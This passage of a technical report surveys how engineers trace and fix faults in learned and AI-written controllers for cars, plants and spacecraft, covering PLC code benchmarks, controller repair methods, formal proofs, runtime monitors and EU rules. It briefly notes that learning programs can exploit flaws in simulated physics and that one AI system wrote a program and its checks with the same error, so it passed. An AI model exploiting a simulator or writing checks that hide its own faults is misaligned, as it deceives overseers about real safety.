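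The track is drawn with computer graphics, though, so a short program can probably find the road by its colour. A real street has shadows, rain, worn markings and pedestrians in varied clothing. A program short enough to read would run into the problem Kästner and colleagues described, which is that nobody can write down what a correct output is.

A more realistic arrangement for a car is a neural network that turns images into distances, speeds and labels, followed by a readable program that decides what to do. This would preserve the kind of signals that helped investigators in Tempe. Investigators could check whether the program responded correctly to a pedestrian labelled as a bicycle, but they would still have to explain the wrong label. For cars, readable controllers therefore solve only part of the fault-tracing problem, and perhaps the easier part. They would help much more in a chemical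 plant with ordinary pressure and temperature sensors.

### AI-written code for factories

Plants already run largely on readable code. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that repeatedly reads its sensors, runs a program and sets its outputs. Writing these programs for a mid-sized plant can occupy ten engineers for more than a year, according to *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the automation company ABB. Their system uses language models to turn a plant's written requirements into control diagrams. On 65 test cases from ten plant descriptions, it made 98.6 per cent of the connections correctly, and they estimate that it could save 94 to 96 per cent of the labour.

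These systems translate requirements that people have written rather than searching for the highest reward, so engineers can trace a piece of code back to its purpose, which they often cannot do with Bosio and Mueller's programs.

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaPLC*, describe a system from the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA that also tests and repairs its code. After any edit, it discards all earlier test results and reruns the checks. In one oil-refinery example, the controller had to use a setting of 500 when the flow was low and 2500 when a sensor failed. The first program compiled without errors but used 2500 when the system simulated low flow. The system traced the error to a single value shared by both cases, corrected it and repeated the tests.

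The overall results were more modest. Averaged over seven language models, 72.6 per cent of the programs for 117 small tasks passed a formal check by satisfying at least 80 per cent of the stated properties. On 65 tasks within larger projects, programs scored an average of 52.2 out of 100 for matching the outputs of a reference program, and those that failed to compile or run scored zero. The formal check was also inconclusive for every property of the 32 programs that contained timers, which are common in industrial control. Development time on KUKA's internal projects still fell by a reported average of 45 per cent, so engineers may find such code useful as a first draft even if it is often wrong.

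*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests AI-written programs on a simulated plant. Its 100 tasks include positioning machines, moving workpieces and sharing equipment between jobs. Each program was run under several conditions, such as with slower or faster devices. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 83.96 per cent of the easy cases but only 24.51 per cent of the hard ones, in which independent jobs compete for the same equipment. On hard tasks that involved moving machinery, 65 per cent of GPT-5.5's test runs broke a safety rule.

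All the programs were first checked for the right format and signals. Among the cases whose programs passed, between 31 and 88 per cent still failed or acted unsafely, depending on the language model. This basic check did not compile the code or prove anything about it, so stricter checks could still help. But four more elaborate systems, which added compilers, formal checks or other tests, brought no consistent improvement. Kim and colleagues had adapted these systems to their benchmark and limited their budgets, so the original versions might do better.

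In one example, a program closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and raises the lift. If the gripper takes slightly longer to close, the lift rises without the workpiece. Someone reading only the code may not notice this fault, but an engineer who knows the equipment would ask why the program relies on a timer when a sensor could confirm the grip.

Another program could not hand over a workpiece because it waited for the receiving device to confirm receipt before letting go, and the device could not confirm receipt until the program let go. One of the more elaborate systems had written both the program and its formal checks, and made the same error about the sensor in both, so the program passed every check.

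Newer language models will probably do better. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini matched GPT-4o-mini's result on Car Racing with 346 requests instead of 2,000. Kim and colleagues have not compared their simulated plant with physical equipment, so failure rates in a real factory could be higher or lower.

### When does a program stop being readable?

None of these studies measured how long a controller can get before people can no longer find a fault in it. The pendulum rule is surely short enough. The control logic of a large plant, according to Koziolek and colleagues, can fill thousands of diagrams with hundreds of thousands of standard blocks. Engineers can work with this logic because they rarely need to read all of it. Each diagram covers one part of the plant, the blocks come from tested libraries, and engineers can use a device's name to trace it back to the written requirements.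 In Koziolek and colleagues' example of a fertiliser reactor, one diagram has 11 main blocks and 32 connections.

A program's length is a poor guide to how easy it is to understand. The 59-line lander program is easier to understand than the 25-line ball-in-cup program. It divides the descent into three ranges of height, and within each range most tests have an obvious purpose, such as braking a fast descent or correcting a tilt. The ball-in-cup program depends on how its commands build up a swing over several seconds, and a reader has to simulate that motion mentally or watch it on a screen.

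A longer search does not necessarily produce longer programs. Guo and colleagues' code shrank from 80 to 59 lines as its performance improved, although Siboni and colleagues found that their better programs tended to be longer. Designers could make the search penalise length, unused rules and misleading names, which might produce cleaner code. But shorter code can still be obscure, and under such a penalty the search could drop a rule that matters only in rare emergencies.

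For fault tracing, a more useful question is probably how much of a program an engineer has to consider at once. In the steel mill, the engineer needed two comparisons and the recorded thickness. In the hard PLC tasks, a program may handle more than a hundred signals, and two jobs can block each other even though the code for each makes sense separately. Splitting such a program into short, well-named pieces makes each one easier to read, but an engineer looking for the deadlock still has to work out how the pieces and the machinery affect one another.

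## What does it take to change a controller's logic safely?

After finding a bad line in a program, an engineer still has to change it, and the effect of the change depends on the machine as well as the code. The pendulum program from Bosio and Mueller's search shows how much readable code helps, because the program is very short and a reader can work out the pendulum's physics by hand.

### A small edit to a readable program

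When the pendulum is near upright, the program's command is 5a − 0.9w, where a is the angle from upright and w is the speed of rotation. Suppose an engineer wants a gentler catch and lowers the 5 to 4.8. The engineer can tell from the code that the response to the angle will be 4 per cent weaker, but not whether the pendulum will still balance.

To find out, the engineer needs the physics. When the pendulum leans by a small angle θ, gravity accelerates it away from upright by (g/l)θ, where g is 9.81 m/s² and l, the length of the rod, is 0.5 metres. Let k and d be the program's two numbers, b the friction, which is 0.4 in Bosio and Mueller's equation, and c the acceleration that one unit of command produces. Then

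θ″ = (g/l − ck)θ − (b + cd)θ′

where θ′ is the speed at which the lean grows and θ″ is its acceleration. The pendulum returns to upright only if ck is greater than g/l, which is 19.62.

Bosio and Mueller do not give c, so these figures are an illustration. If the motor can supply 1 newton-metre and the pendulum is a 1-kilogram weight at the end of a massless 0.5-metre rod, then c = 1/(1 × 0.5²) = 4.

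| k | ck | ck − 19.62 | What a small lean does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.38 | halves about every 7 seconds |
| 4.905 | 19.62 | 0 | stays as it is |
| 4.8 | 19.2 | −0.42 | doubles about every 7 seconds |

The engineer's 4 per cent change is therefore enough to make the pendulum fall. With k at 5, however, the engineer could lower the other number on the same line from 0.9 to zero, and the pendulum would still return to upright after a small push, although it would sway on the way. The program contains neither the length of the rod nor the strength of the motor, so a reader cannot tell from it which of the two numbers is critical.

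A simulated test could easily miss the mistake. An episode of 1,000 steps lasts 15 seconds, and a pendulum caught one degree from upright would still be leaning less than 5 degrees at the end. It would take about 25 seconds to lean past about 12 degrees, beyond which the motor can't hold it.

The value of c also needs checking. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018), the collection of control tasks that includes this pendulum, gives the motor's strength as a sixth of what it takes to lift the weight from horizontal. That would make c 19.62/6, or 3.27, and ck only 16.35, too low for even the published program to balance the pendulum. Since the program did balance it in simulation, c must be above 3.92, which makes the motor at least a fifth as strong as the lift requires. Either the sixth is approximate or the printed equation does not quite match the simulated machine.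 An engineer should check the simulator's model file before changing the 5. If c is 4, a weight 3 per cent heavier would make the unedited program fail too.

Bosio and Mueller note that a local stability analysis would be trivial for their program, though they did not carry one out. The calculation above amounts to such an analysis, and it is easy because the formula is short.

The same analysis works on a neural network. An engineer can tilt the simulated pendulum slightly and divide the change in the network's command by the change in angle to get k. The engineer can then predict whether the controller balances without readable code. But changing k is much harder, because the network has no single number to edit.

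### What retraining can break

Engineers usually change a network by training it further on the situations in which it failed, but this can damage behavior that already worked. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that has to reach a patient's bed within a time limit after an alarm. It succeeds from nearly everywhere in the house, but loiters if it starts in the kitchen. Engineers could train it on more runs from the kitchen, but the weights that steer it out of the kitchen also steer it out of the living room. If the new training uses only kitchen runs, it doesn't penalize changes that ruin the living room route.

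Engineers can mix in runs from the living room. This protects the runs they include but gives little assurance about starting points between them. There may also be no setting of the weights that lets a network of that size succeed from every starting point.

As with the corrected braking rule, feedback can also take the retrained robot to places where the old controller seldom went.

Kresse and colleagues, whose work on cruise control showed how hard it can be to find the harmful command, also retrained one learned cruise controller five separate times, with a reward for keeping its distance. They examined each attempt at ten stages. At every stage, some runs that began close to the point where braking could no longer prevent a collision still ended in one, and in some attempts the controller's overall score fell substantially.

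### Protecting what already works

To limit the side effects of retraining, Lu and colleagues propose a more modest goal, which they call Repair with Preservation. The new controller must still succeed from every starting point where the old one provably did, and should succeed from as many others as possible. This problem always has a solution, because the old controller already meets the requirement and engineers can keep it.

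Their algorithm, ISAR, relies on a measure of how well each run meets the requirement. For a vehicle that must stay within certain limits, this margin is the closest it comes to either limit, and it is negative if the vehicle crosses one. ISAR works as follows:

1. It divides the starting states into small regions. For each region, a checking program tries to prove that the controller always succeeds, and a simulator runs 100 random starts.
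2. It picks a region with failures, beginning with the one closest to success.
3. It changes all the network's weights slightly at random and scores the result. It keeps changes that raise the score and a few that lower it, which helps it escape dead ends. It rejects any change that makes a protected start fail.
4. It adds newly repaired regions to the protected ones and moves on to the next failure.
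5. When it has finished, it runs the proofs again.

The score is

average margin of the failing starts + λ × average log(margin of the protected starts)

where λ sets how much weight protection gets. The logarithm plunges as a margin approaches zero, so the search avoids changes that bring a protected start close to failure.

Lu and colleagues compared ISAR with the same random search without protection on two simulated machines. One was an underwater vehicle that scans a pipe and has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from it for 30 seconds. The other was the mountain car.

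| Machine and method | Failed regions repaired | Proven regions that lost their proof | Proven regions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle, unprotected | 730 of 896 | 9 of 141 | 132 |
| Underwater vehicle, ISAR | 730 of 896 | 0 of 141 | 173 |
| Mountain car, unprotected | 189 of 523 | 29 of 366 | 485 |
| Mountain car, ISAR | 123 of 523 | 0 of 366 | 469 |

Protecting starting points did not reduce the number of repairs for the underwater vehicle, but it reduced them by about a third for the mountain car, which supports the idea that starting points compete. Lu and colleagues also tried adjusting the weights by following the slope of the score, as in ordinary training. On both machines, every step they tried made at least one protected starting point fail, so this method produced no repairs.

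A region counts as "repaired" once 100 random starts from it all succeed. This doesn't prove that every start will succeed, but it lets engineers be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of the region's starts fail. Even after the repair, the checking program could prove success for only 173 of the underwater vehicle's 2,000 regions. The proofs take an average of 233 seconds per region, or about 130 hours of processor time for all 2,000, so ISAR runs them only at the beginning and the end.

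The preservation is also narrower than the name suggests. Before the repair, the mountain car had 11 regions with neither a proof nor a known failure, which ISAR does not protect. ISAR repaired 123 of the 523 failed regions, which should have left 400, but Lu and colleagues report 410. Since no proven region lost its proof, 10 of the 11 unprotected regions must have developed a failure. They write that in the worst case a repair of this kind introduces no new errors, but their figures contradict this for starts that worked and had no proof.

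ISAR also preserves outcomes without necessarily preserving the commands that produce them. It changes every weight, so the car may take a different route from a starting point where it still reaches the target. The proof would not show this change, even if a passenger or another driver had come to rely on the old route.

### Provable repair without a loop

Engineers can get much stronger guarantees for a network whose outputs do not affect its later inputs. In one method, they specify the required output for certain inputs, for example that it must be at least 0.5 for every input in some small range, and a solver looks for new weights that meet this constraint. Another method, REASSURE, leaves the original network unchanged and adds small patch networks that correct the output around the faulty inputs. With either method, engineers can prove that the repaired network meets their requirements.

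In a closed loop, the hard part is deciding which command to constrain and how. In the wet-road crash described earlier, no constraint on the last command would have helped, because the harmful one came three and a half seconds before. Before using a solver, someone has to find that harmful command and work out which alternatives would have kept the car safe afterwards.

### A repair that works backwards from the failure

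Kresse and colleagues built ReachECO to do this. "ECO" comes from chip design, where an "engineering change order" is a small correction to an existing circuit that saves engineers from redesigning it.

The method requires a differentiable weightless controller. Such a controller first compares each input with a series of thresholds, checking, for example, whether the gap is more than 10 metres, more than 12.5 metres and so on. The yes-or-no answers pass through layers of small lookup tables, and the number of ones in the final layer's output determines the command. Engineers can train the controller much like an ordinary neural network. The thresholds divide all possible inputs into a finite number of cells, and the command is the same everywhere within a cell. The cruise controller has 81 thresholds for the gap and 81 for the closing speed, which makes 82 × 82 = 6,724 cells.

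ReachECO alternates between checking forwards and searching backwards:

1. **Forward check.** It starts with boxes that cover every permitted starting state. For each box, it looks up the controller's command and calculates a new box that contains every state the machine could reach by the next decision, along with everything in between. It repeats this step after step, which is a form of reachability analysis.
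2. **Search for a better command.** If a box leads to an unsafe state, the program looks for another command that would avoid it. The new command must leave a safe choice at the next decision, whichever of the possible states the machine ends up in.
3. **Backtracking.** If no command works, it is already too late. The program goes back one decision and searches again, now requiring safety for one step more. It records the hopeless boxes as part of the losing set, the states from which failure is unavoidable.
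4. **Joint constraints.** Each successful search yields a list of commands that would work in the cells along the way. Different failures may need different commands in the same cell, and a cell can have only one. A solver therefore looks for a single choice that satisfies all the lists and stays close to the original controller. If there is none, the program backtracks further on the failures that conflict.
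5. **Local patch.** It stores a correction for each repaired cell and adds it to the controller's output there. Everywhere else it adds zero.
6. **Recheck.** It resumes the forward check from the earliest step that the patch affects, because the new commands may take the machine somewhere new.

The process ends when every state reachable at the next step is already among those reachable at the current one. No new states can be reached after that, so the controller is safe for all time in the model. For some tasks, the program instead proves safety for a fixed number of steps or until the machine reaches its goal. It may also return "unknown".

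In the wet-road crash, the backward search would have to go through about 35 decisions to reach the one that mattered, so it helps a lot to record hopeless boxes or supply the losing set in advance.

### Results on three machines

Kresse and colleagues trained five cruise controllers of this kind. Before repair, each controller collided in 12 to 33 per cent of its test runs. ReachECO repaired all five and proved each one safe for all time. The controllers' average score rose from 2,434 to 3,861, largely because the penalty for a collision is 2,000 points.

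The researchers compared the repairs with other methods. A change of 1 in the table is the difference between coasting and full braking. The average includes states where the command did not change.

| Method | Proved safe | States with a changed command | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Losing set known* | | | |
| ReachECO | yes | 8.2% | 0.036 |
| Retraining the same kind of controller | yes | 96.9% | 0.324 |
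| Retraining ordinary networks | yes | 47.8% | 0.036 |
| REASSURE patch on one ordinary network | not checked | 1.2% | 0.003 |
| *Losing set unknown* | | | |
| ReachECO | yes | 12.6% | 0.057 |
| Retraining an ordinary network | no | 41.4% | 0.151 |

The 96.9 per cent figure is the clearest measurement here of how retraining affects the rest of a controller's behaviour. Half of the retraining examples were safe ones from the original controller, included to preserve its behaviour, but the retrained controller's commands still differed almost everywhere.

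The comparison with the 47.8 per cent is less clear, because the average change was the same as for ReachECO. Retraining the ordinary networks therefore produced many tiny changes, while ReachECO made fewer and larger ones. Where ReachECO intervened, it changed the command by a little under half of full braking on average. The better choice depends on the machine. Passengers would probably not notice a tiny change spread over half of all situations, but an engineer reviewing the changes will find a short list of cells much easier to check.

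The REASSURE patch changed even less, but the network it repaired had been safer to begin with. The checking tool could not analyze the patched version, so nobody knows whether the repair made the car safe.

In the second task, a simulated car had to steer past two obstacles. The original controller had no unsafe runs in 1,000 tests, but ReachECO could not prove it safe because the forward check found a possible violation after three decisions. ReachECO then changed 39 of the controller's 40,000 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof succeeded. Some of those cells lie in regions that the test runs almost never entered. Kresse and colleagues say that the tests may have missed a rare failure, or the check may have been too cautious, since its boxes are larger than the sets of states the car can really reach. The test results are consistent with either explanation, because 1,000 safe runs rule out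 only failure rates above about 0.3 per cent. If the check was too cautious, the patch corrected a fault that did not exist. This does little harm if the new commands are as good as the old ones, but an investigator cannot assume that every patched cell was defective.

The third task was docking a spacecraft without exceeding a speed limit that falls as the craft approaches, from about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres to 0.2 m/s at the dock. One of the three controllers broke the limit in about 24 per cent of test runs from the permitted starting region. ReachECO repaired it in just over an hour by changing 3,309 of nearly 700 million cells. Another controller passed without changes, but it still broke the limit in 4.4 per cent of runs from a circle of starting points 130 metres from the dock, most of which lie outside the permitted region. These violations do not invalidate its proof, which covers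 only runs that start inside that region.

### What the proofs assume

These machines have two to four state quantities each, and Kresse and colleagues call scaling to more quantities the most important challenge ahead. They also worked out the box calculations separately for each machine. A manufacturer with an ordinary neural network would have to train a controller of the special kind before using the method. No one has shown how to apply it to camera images.

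The cruise-control results also come from a simulated car that can brake at 100 m/s², more than ten times as hard as a real car on a dry road. From a closing speed of 20 m/s it stops in two decisions, whereas a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25. With a real car at everyday speeds, the search would therefore have to go back much further, unless engineers supplied the losing set.

Every proof also depends on the model of the machine. A patch could fail as Tran and colleagues' cruise-control network did when they added friction to the model. The risk is greater because ReachECO favors small changes and does not require a safety margin beyond what the proof needs. Tassa and colleagues warn that learning programs are good at exploiting flaws in simulated physics. A repair search that accepts any command that is safe in the model could exploit them too, for example by relying on stronger brakes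 than any real car has.

### Is a proven patch enough?

To change a controller's logic safely, engineers need to be able to locate the relevant part, predict the effect of the change, leave other behaviour intact and confirm the result.

| Route | Locate | Predict | Leave intact | Confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a short program | usually | only with the machine's physics | commands yes, whole runs uncertain | tests, sometimes a proof |
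| Retraining a network | no | no | no | tests, sometimes a proof |
| ISAR | no | no | outcomes only, from proven regions | proofs for some regions, samples for others |
| ReachECO | yes, as a list of cells | yes, for commands and the stated requirement | commands yes, whole runs uncertain | proof within the model |

On these conditions, ReachECO does at least as well as editing a program by hand, even though nobody can say why the original controller chose the commands it did. Bosio and Mueller want engineers to understand the consequences of a change, and an engineer who lowers the 5 in the pendulum program to 4.8 can read every symbol and still be wrong about what the change will do. An engineer with a ReachECO patch has an exact list of the commands that will change and, provided the model is right, a proof that the car will not hit the one ahead.

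A defender of readable code could raise the serious objection that the proof covers only the consequence someone wrote down. A requirement of "no collision" with the car ahead does not rule out braking so sharply that the driver behind cannot react. Someone reading a short rule might think of that driver, but a solver checks only the requirements it is given. Engineers can add requirements only for the hazards they think of.

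How much this matters depends partly on whether people can read the patch, even if they cannot read the controller. The cruise-control patch has about 90 cells, and on a chart of gap against closing speed they cluster along the line past which it is too late to brake. An engineer can recognise this as "brake harder when there is barely room to stop" and ask whether it will cause trouble in traffic. Nobody could review the spacecraft's patch this way, because it has 3,309 cells, each defined by four ranges. A patch of that size meets the demand only for the speed limit, and engineers would have to test for any other consequences.

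A patch also doesn't fix the cause of the fault. If the cruise controllers collided because the reward gave too much weight to gentle driving, the next controller trained with that reward will probably have the same fault in different cells, and will need a new patch and a new proof.

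## Could proofs, backup controllers and safety rules do the job instead?

ReachECO made five cruise controllers provably safe in its model, although nobody could read them. Some engineers would rely on this kind of evidence for learned controllers in general, because they think they need to show what the machine will do but not why the network does it. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a set of slides from an aircraft supplier, concedes that engineers cannot trace anything in a learned component's code back to a requirement. It proposes leaving the component unchanged and adding monitors that switch to a safe alternative when it misbehaves. The component "may still contain surprises", but the monitors should keep them from affecting safety.

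Engineers can use proofs to check the machine before it goes into use, or build in protection that acts while it runs. Both can prevent accidents even if no one can interpret the network, but they help less with finding the cause when an accident happens anyway.

### Proving what a network will do

Engineers usually test a learned controller by simulating it from many random starting points. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2024), a European Space Agency project page, points out that this leaves the points in between untested. Reachability analysis, which ReachECO uses for its forward check, covers those points too. ReachECO can look up the command for each box of states, but with an ordinary neural network, the program first has to work out the range of commands the network could give for each box.

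Suppose a neuron computes 2a − 3b + 1, and both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The sum ranges from −2 (when a is 0 and b is 1) to 3 (when a is 1 and b is 0), so the neuron's output after the ReLU lies between 0 and 3. The program repeats this for every neuron, layer by layer, until it has a range for the command.

It then moves the machine forward by one step. Suppose the gap to the car ahead is 40 to 42 metres, the closing speed is 9 to 10 m/s, and the network brakes at 3 to 5 m/s² for every combination of gap and speed in those ranges.

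| | Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 40 to 42 | 9 to 10 |
| 0.1 s later | 39 to 41.15 | 8.5 to 9.7 |

The new box is larger than necessary because it includes a car with the shortest gap, the highest closing speed and the weakest braking, even though a sensible network would brake hardest in that situation. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, explains that this overestimate grows in a closed loop because the network's outputs influence its next inputs. After enough steps, the box may include a collision that could never happen, which makes the program's result inconclusive. The program can reduce the overestimate by splitting the starting box into smaller ones or tracking how the quantities depend on one another, but both take more computing.

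Such proofs have become fast for small problems. The tool in *Closing the Loop* proved the standard cruise-control problem safe over 50 steps in half a second, while four other tools took between 10 and 111 seconds and a fifth failed. The tool proved six of the eight benchmark problems whose requirements hold. No tool could prove the other two, a small drone with 12 state variables and a docking spacecraft with only four, so the number of variables is not the only obstacle. The researchers also replaced continuous motion with fixed time steps, so the proofs don't cover what happens between steps.

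### A spacecraft checked region by region

*Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods* (Evans and Armellin, 2026) uses a formula instead of a box. In its first test case, a spacecraft has to meet a target about 700 metres away, and the flight takes roughly three hours and twenty minutes. A neural network with five layers of 32 neurons sets the direction of thrust. It was trained on 10 million examples of the best direction.

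The method has five steps:

1. It inserts the network into the equations of motion, so that the whole flight depends only on where the spacecraft starts.
2. It calculates the flight from the middle of a region of starting points, along with a polynomial that predicts how the result changes for other starting points in the region.
3. If the polynomial's estimated error is too large, it halves the region and tries again.
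4. It calculates a range that contains every value the polynomial can take in the region, and widens it by the estimated error.
5. It compares the worst value with the mission's tolerance.

The result of interest here is the closest approach to the target, in both position and speed:

score = ½ × [(position error / 5 m)² + (speed error / 0.01 m/s)²]

The method divided the 110-by-300-metre starting area into 35 regions. A region passes if the score cannot exceed 1 for any start inside it. Thirty passed, covering 92.2 per cent of the area. The five that failed all lie in a strip about 14 metres wide along one edge, where the score could reach 2.33, equivalent to missing the target by about 11 metres with no error in speed. A failed region may still contain only successful flights, because the calculated range of scores can be too wide.

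Mission planners could use such a map to let the network take over only when the spacecraft is in one of the 30 regions that passed.

The second test case was a flight from Earth to Mars lasting about three years. The spacecraft had to arrive near Mars at no more than about 326 m/s relative to the planet, 10 per cent above the fastest arrival in 10,000 optimal flights. The method divided the starting positions into 478 regions. Even the smallest displacement from the planned starting point in either of two directions put the spacecraft in a region that failed. Evans and Armellin write that one could argue the controller is inadequate, and suggest retraining it and checking it again. The method provided this useful information without anyone having to read the network.

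The guarantee is weaker than the "validated safety certificate" promised on ESA's page. The method sets its allowance for error by extrapolating from the sizes of the polynomial's terms. If the terms of successive degrees have total sizes of 8, 4, 2 and 1, it estimates the next at 0.5 and uses that as the allowance. But the polynomial also omits all the later terms, and if they keep halving, the full error could be as large as 1. There is also no proof that the trend continues. A strict bound on all the omitted terms would make the method more convincing.

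The method also requires a network whose output changes smoothly, as this one's does because it uses sine functions. The cruise-control network uses ReLU neurons, which have a sharp corner at zero, so the method would not work on it without changes. The tests varied only the starting position, not the starting speed, the accuracy of the sensors or the strength of the thrusters. Evans and Armellin report no computing times, so it is hard to judge how well the method would scale to a larger network.

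### What a proof can exclude

Suppose the spacecraft starts in a region covered by a sound proof and still misses its target. The proof rules out a miss if all its assumptions are true, so at least one was false. The assumptions therefore give investigators a list of possible causes. Perhaps a thruster was weak, the navigation system reported the wrong position, or the operators loaded a different version of the network. Investigators can check each of these with measurements or records, without looking inside the network.

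But this rules out a fault in the network only under the model's assumptions. Tran and colleagues' model left out friction, for example. An investigator could say that the model was wrong, and also that a good controller should tolerate a little friction. The proof can't show whether the engineers should change the model or the controller.

A failed proof is even less specific about the cause. Evans and Armellin's map shows where the spacecraft should not start, but engineers still have to find out whether the training examples, the size of the network or something else caused the weakness.

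### A backup that takes over

The best-known form of runtime protection is the Simplex architecture. As *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes it, a capable but not fully trusted controller runs the machine, and a simple, safe controller takes over when a monitor detects danger. Engineers originally used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update controllers while they were running.

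The safe controller can have a narrower job than the neural network, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental. In the cruise-control example, the controller only has to brake, so engineers can check it thoroughly even if they can't check the network.

The monitor has to act before the car enters the losing set, while the backup can still succeed. The corrected braking rule described earlier could serve as this monitor. Set for a dry road, it takes over at a gap of 27 metres when the closing speed is 20 m/s. On the wet road, where the car needs 40 metres, the same monitor acts too late and the car crashes at about 11 m/s. A monitor that gets its distances from the same faulty program as the network will make the same mistake. Under the Collins Aerospace position, safety therefore depends on the monitor's assumptions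 instead of on the network, and those assumptions are at least written down.

*LeLaR* (2025) describes a neural network that was trained entirely in simulation, then used in orbit to turn InnoCube, a small satellite, by commanding its three internal wheels. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026), the network pointed the satellite to within 1 degree on each axis in all seven repeated manoeuvres, while the satellite's conventional controller did so in three of seven. With so few manoeuvres, this is only a rough comparison.

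An independent monitor would have stopped the network if the satellite had exceeded its limits. According to *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026), the satellite would then have received no commands, the wheels would have lost power after a delay, and an operator would have had to reset the system. The flight shows that a network can work in orbit under supervision, but it did not test the supervision, because the monitor never intervened. Sending no commands is also an acceptable backup for a small satellite, but a car at 30 m/s needs a backup that can steer and brake.

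A better test of the takeover itself comes from the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes *Guardrails*, a system that blends the pilot's commands with a backup controller's to keep the aircraft within its limits. In flights between 9 and 20 September 2024, the system passed all 14 test points, some with the pilot deliberately pushing against the limits. It was overriding a person, not a neural network. This matters less than it may seem, because the software has no access to the pilot's reasoning and has to work from the commands alone, but a network could make different mistakes from a pilot's.

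Safety rules can block a dangerous command, but the controller still has to find one that works. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a learned flight controller succeeded in 7 of 36 attempts at one type of mission without protection. With safety rules that could slow it down, nudge it or make it back off, it succeeded in 20 of 36, and in 19 when the researchers repeated the test. The rules made a large difference, but the controller still failed almost half the time.

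Backup controllers and safety rules, like proofs, cover only the dangers that someone wrote down. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most such systems prevent collisions or keep a vehicle on the road, but do not check whether a higher-level command makes sense. A vehicle can do both and still enter a restricted area or use up the energy it needs to finish its trip. Similarly, a monitor that checked only for collisions would not have stopped the Waymo car that passed a school bus after a remote assistant's wrong answer.

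### What a takeover record adds

In the wet-road crash, nothing in the log marked the harmful command. A monitor with the right braking figure would have recorded a takeover at about the time the controller issued that command. The takeover would probably have reduced the crash to a near miss, and the investigator would know from the log where to start reading.

A record that a takeover happened doesn't identify its cause. The network may have chosen badly, another driver may have cut in, a sensor may have given a false reading, or the monitor's limit may have been too strict. The record is more useful if it includes which rule acted and what the monitor measured. *Aero-VPA*, for example, reports how long each rule was active, with an average of 12.9 seconds per mission for the one it calls the barrier. If that figure rose after an update, an engineer would have reason to suspect the update.

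Researchers used ordinary logs to trace a problem on the InnoCube satellite to a component. The satellite's wheels sometimes took up to about 20 seconds to start, and occasionally stopped responding at speeds near zero. By comparing the network's commands with the wheel speeds and the satellite's orientation, the researchers could distinguish wheels that responded late from false spikes in the measurements. They did this without explaining any of the network's weights, but they could not have traced a bad command from the network the same way.

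A monitor that works can also hide a fault in the network, much as a controller can hide worn brakes. If the monitor catches every late braking command, passengers notice nothing, and the network keeps making the same mistake until a situation arises that the monitor doesn't cover. Takeovers help trace faults only if someone investigates them.

### What safety standards expect

The second edition of IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, dates from 2010 and assumes that people write the software. It sets four levels of rigour. Engineers must analyse the impact of every change and repeat the affected checks. The standard recommends formal proof at the higher levels, and above the lowest level it advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults.

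ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, discusses how to combine such standards with AI. It covers, among other arrangements, using a conventional safety function to protect equipment controlled by AI, which is close to the Simplex idea. As a technical report, it contains no requirements, but ISO and IEC intend its successor, TS 22440, to set some. ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, applies to road vehicles. To follow it, manufacturers need a structured argument that the AI is safe enough, with evidence about the training data, the tests and the system's behaviour on the road.

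The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) goes furthest on explanation. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning replaces part of the usual link from requirement to code with "learning assurance", evidence that the developers chose suitable data, controlled the training and checked the result. EASA separates explanations for the crew during a flight from those for engineers and accident investigators, and expects the system to record the data that investigators would need. The paper is guidance and covers systems that assist or work with people, but not fully autonomous ones.

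### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has binding rules for "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires them to record events automatically, and Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months. Article 13 requires enough transparency for users to interpret the output and use it properly. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions, but not those made with systems that run critical infrastructure, which are the closest to the controllers discussed here.

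None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026, mainly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists by name, such as the safety components of road traffic management and water supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Many of the machines in this field fall outside even that schedule. Cars and aircraft have their own legislation, and the Act's main requirements do not apply to them directly. The European Commission must take these requirements into account when it writes rules for AI safety components in aviation. The 2026 regulation moved factory machinery into the same group, but it requires the Commission to add matching requirements, including those on logs, to the machinery rules by August 2028.

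The regulation also narrows what counts as a safety component. A learned controller that only saves steam in a chemical plant has no safety function under the new wording, so it counts only if its malfunction would endanger people. Systems on the market before the deadline are exempt until their design changes significantly. This gives regulators some control over changes, but it could also discourage a company from retraining an old controller with a known fault.

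### Liability without a diagnosis

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products, which treats software as a product, takes effect sooner. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. But if the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and can require it in an easily understandable form, so a file of network weights may not be enough. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. It must also presume a defect or a causal link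 if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

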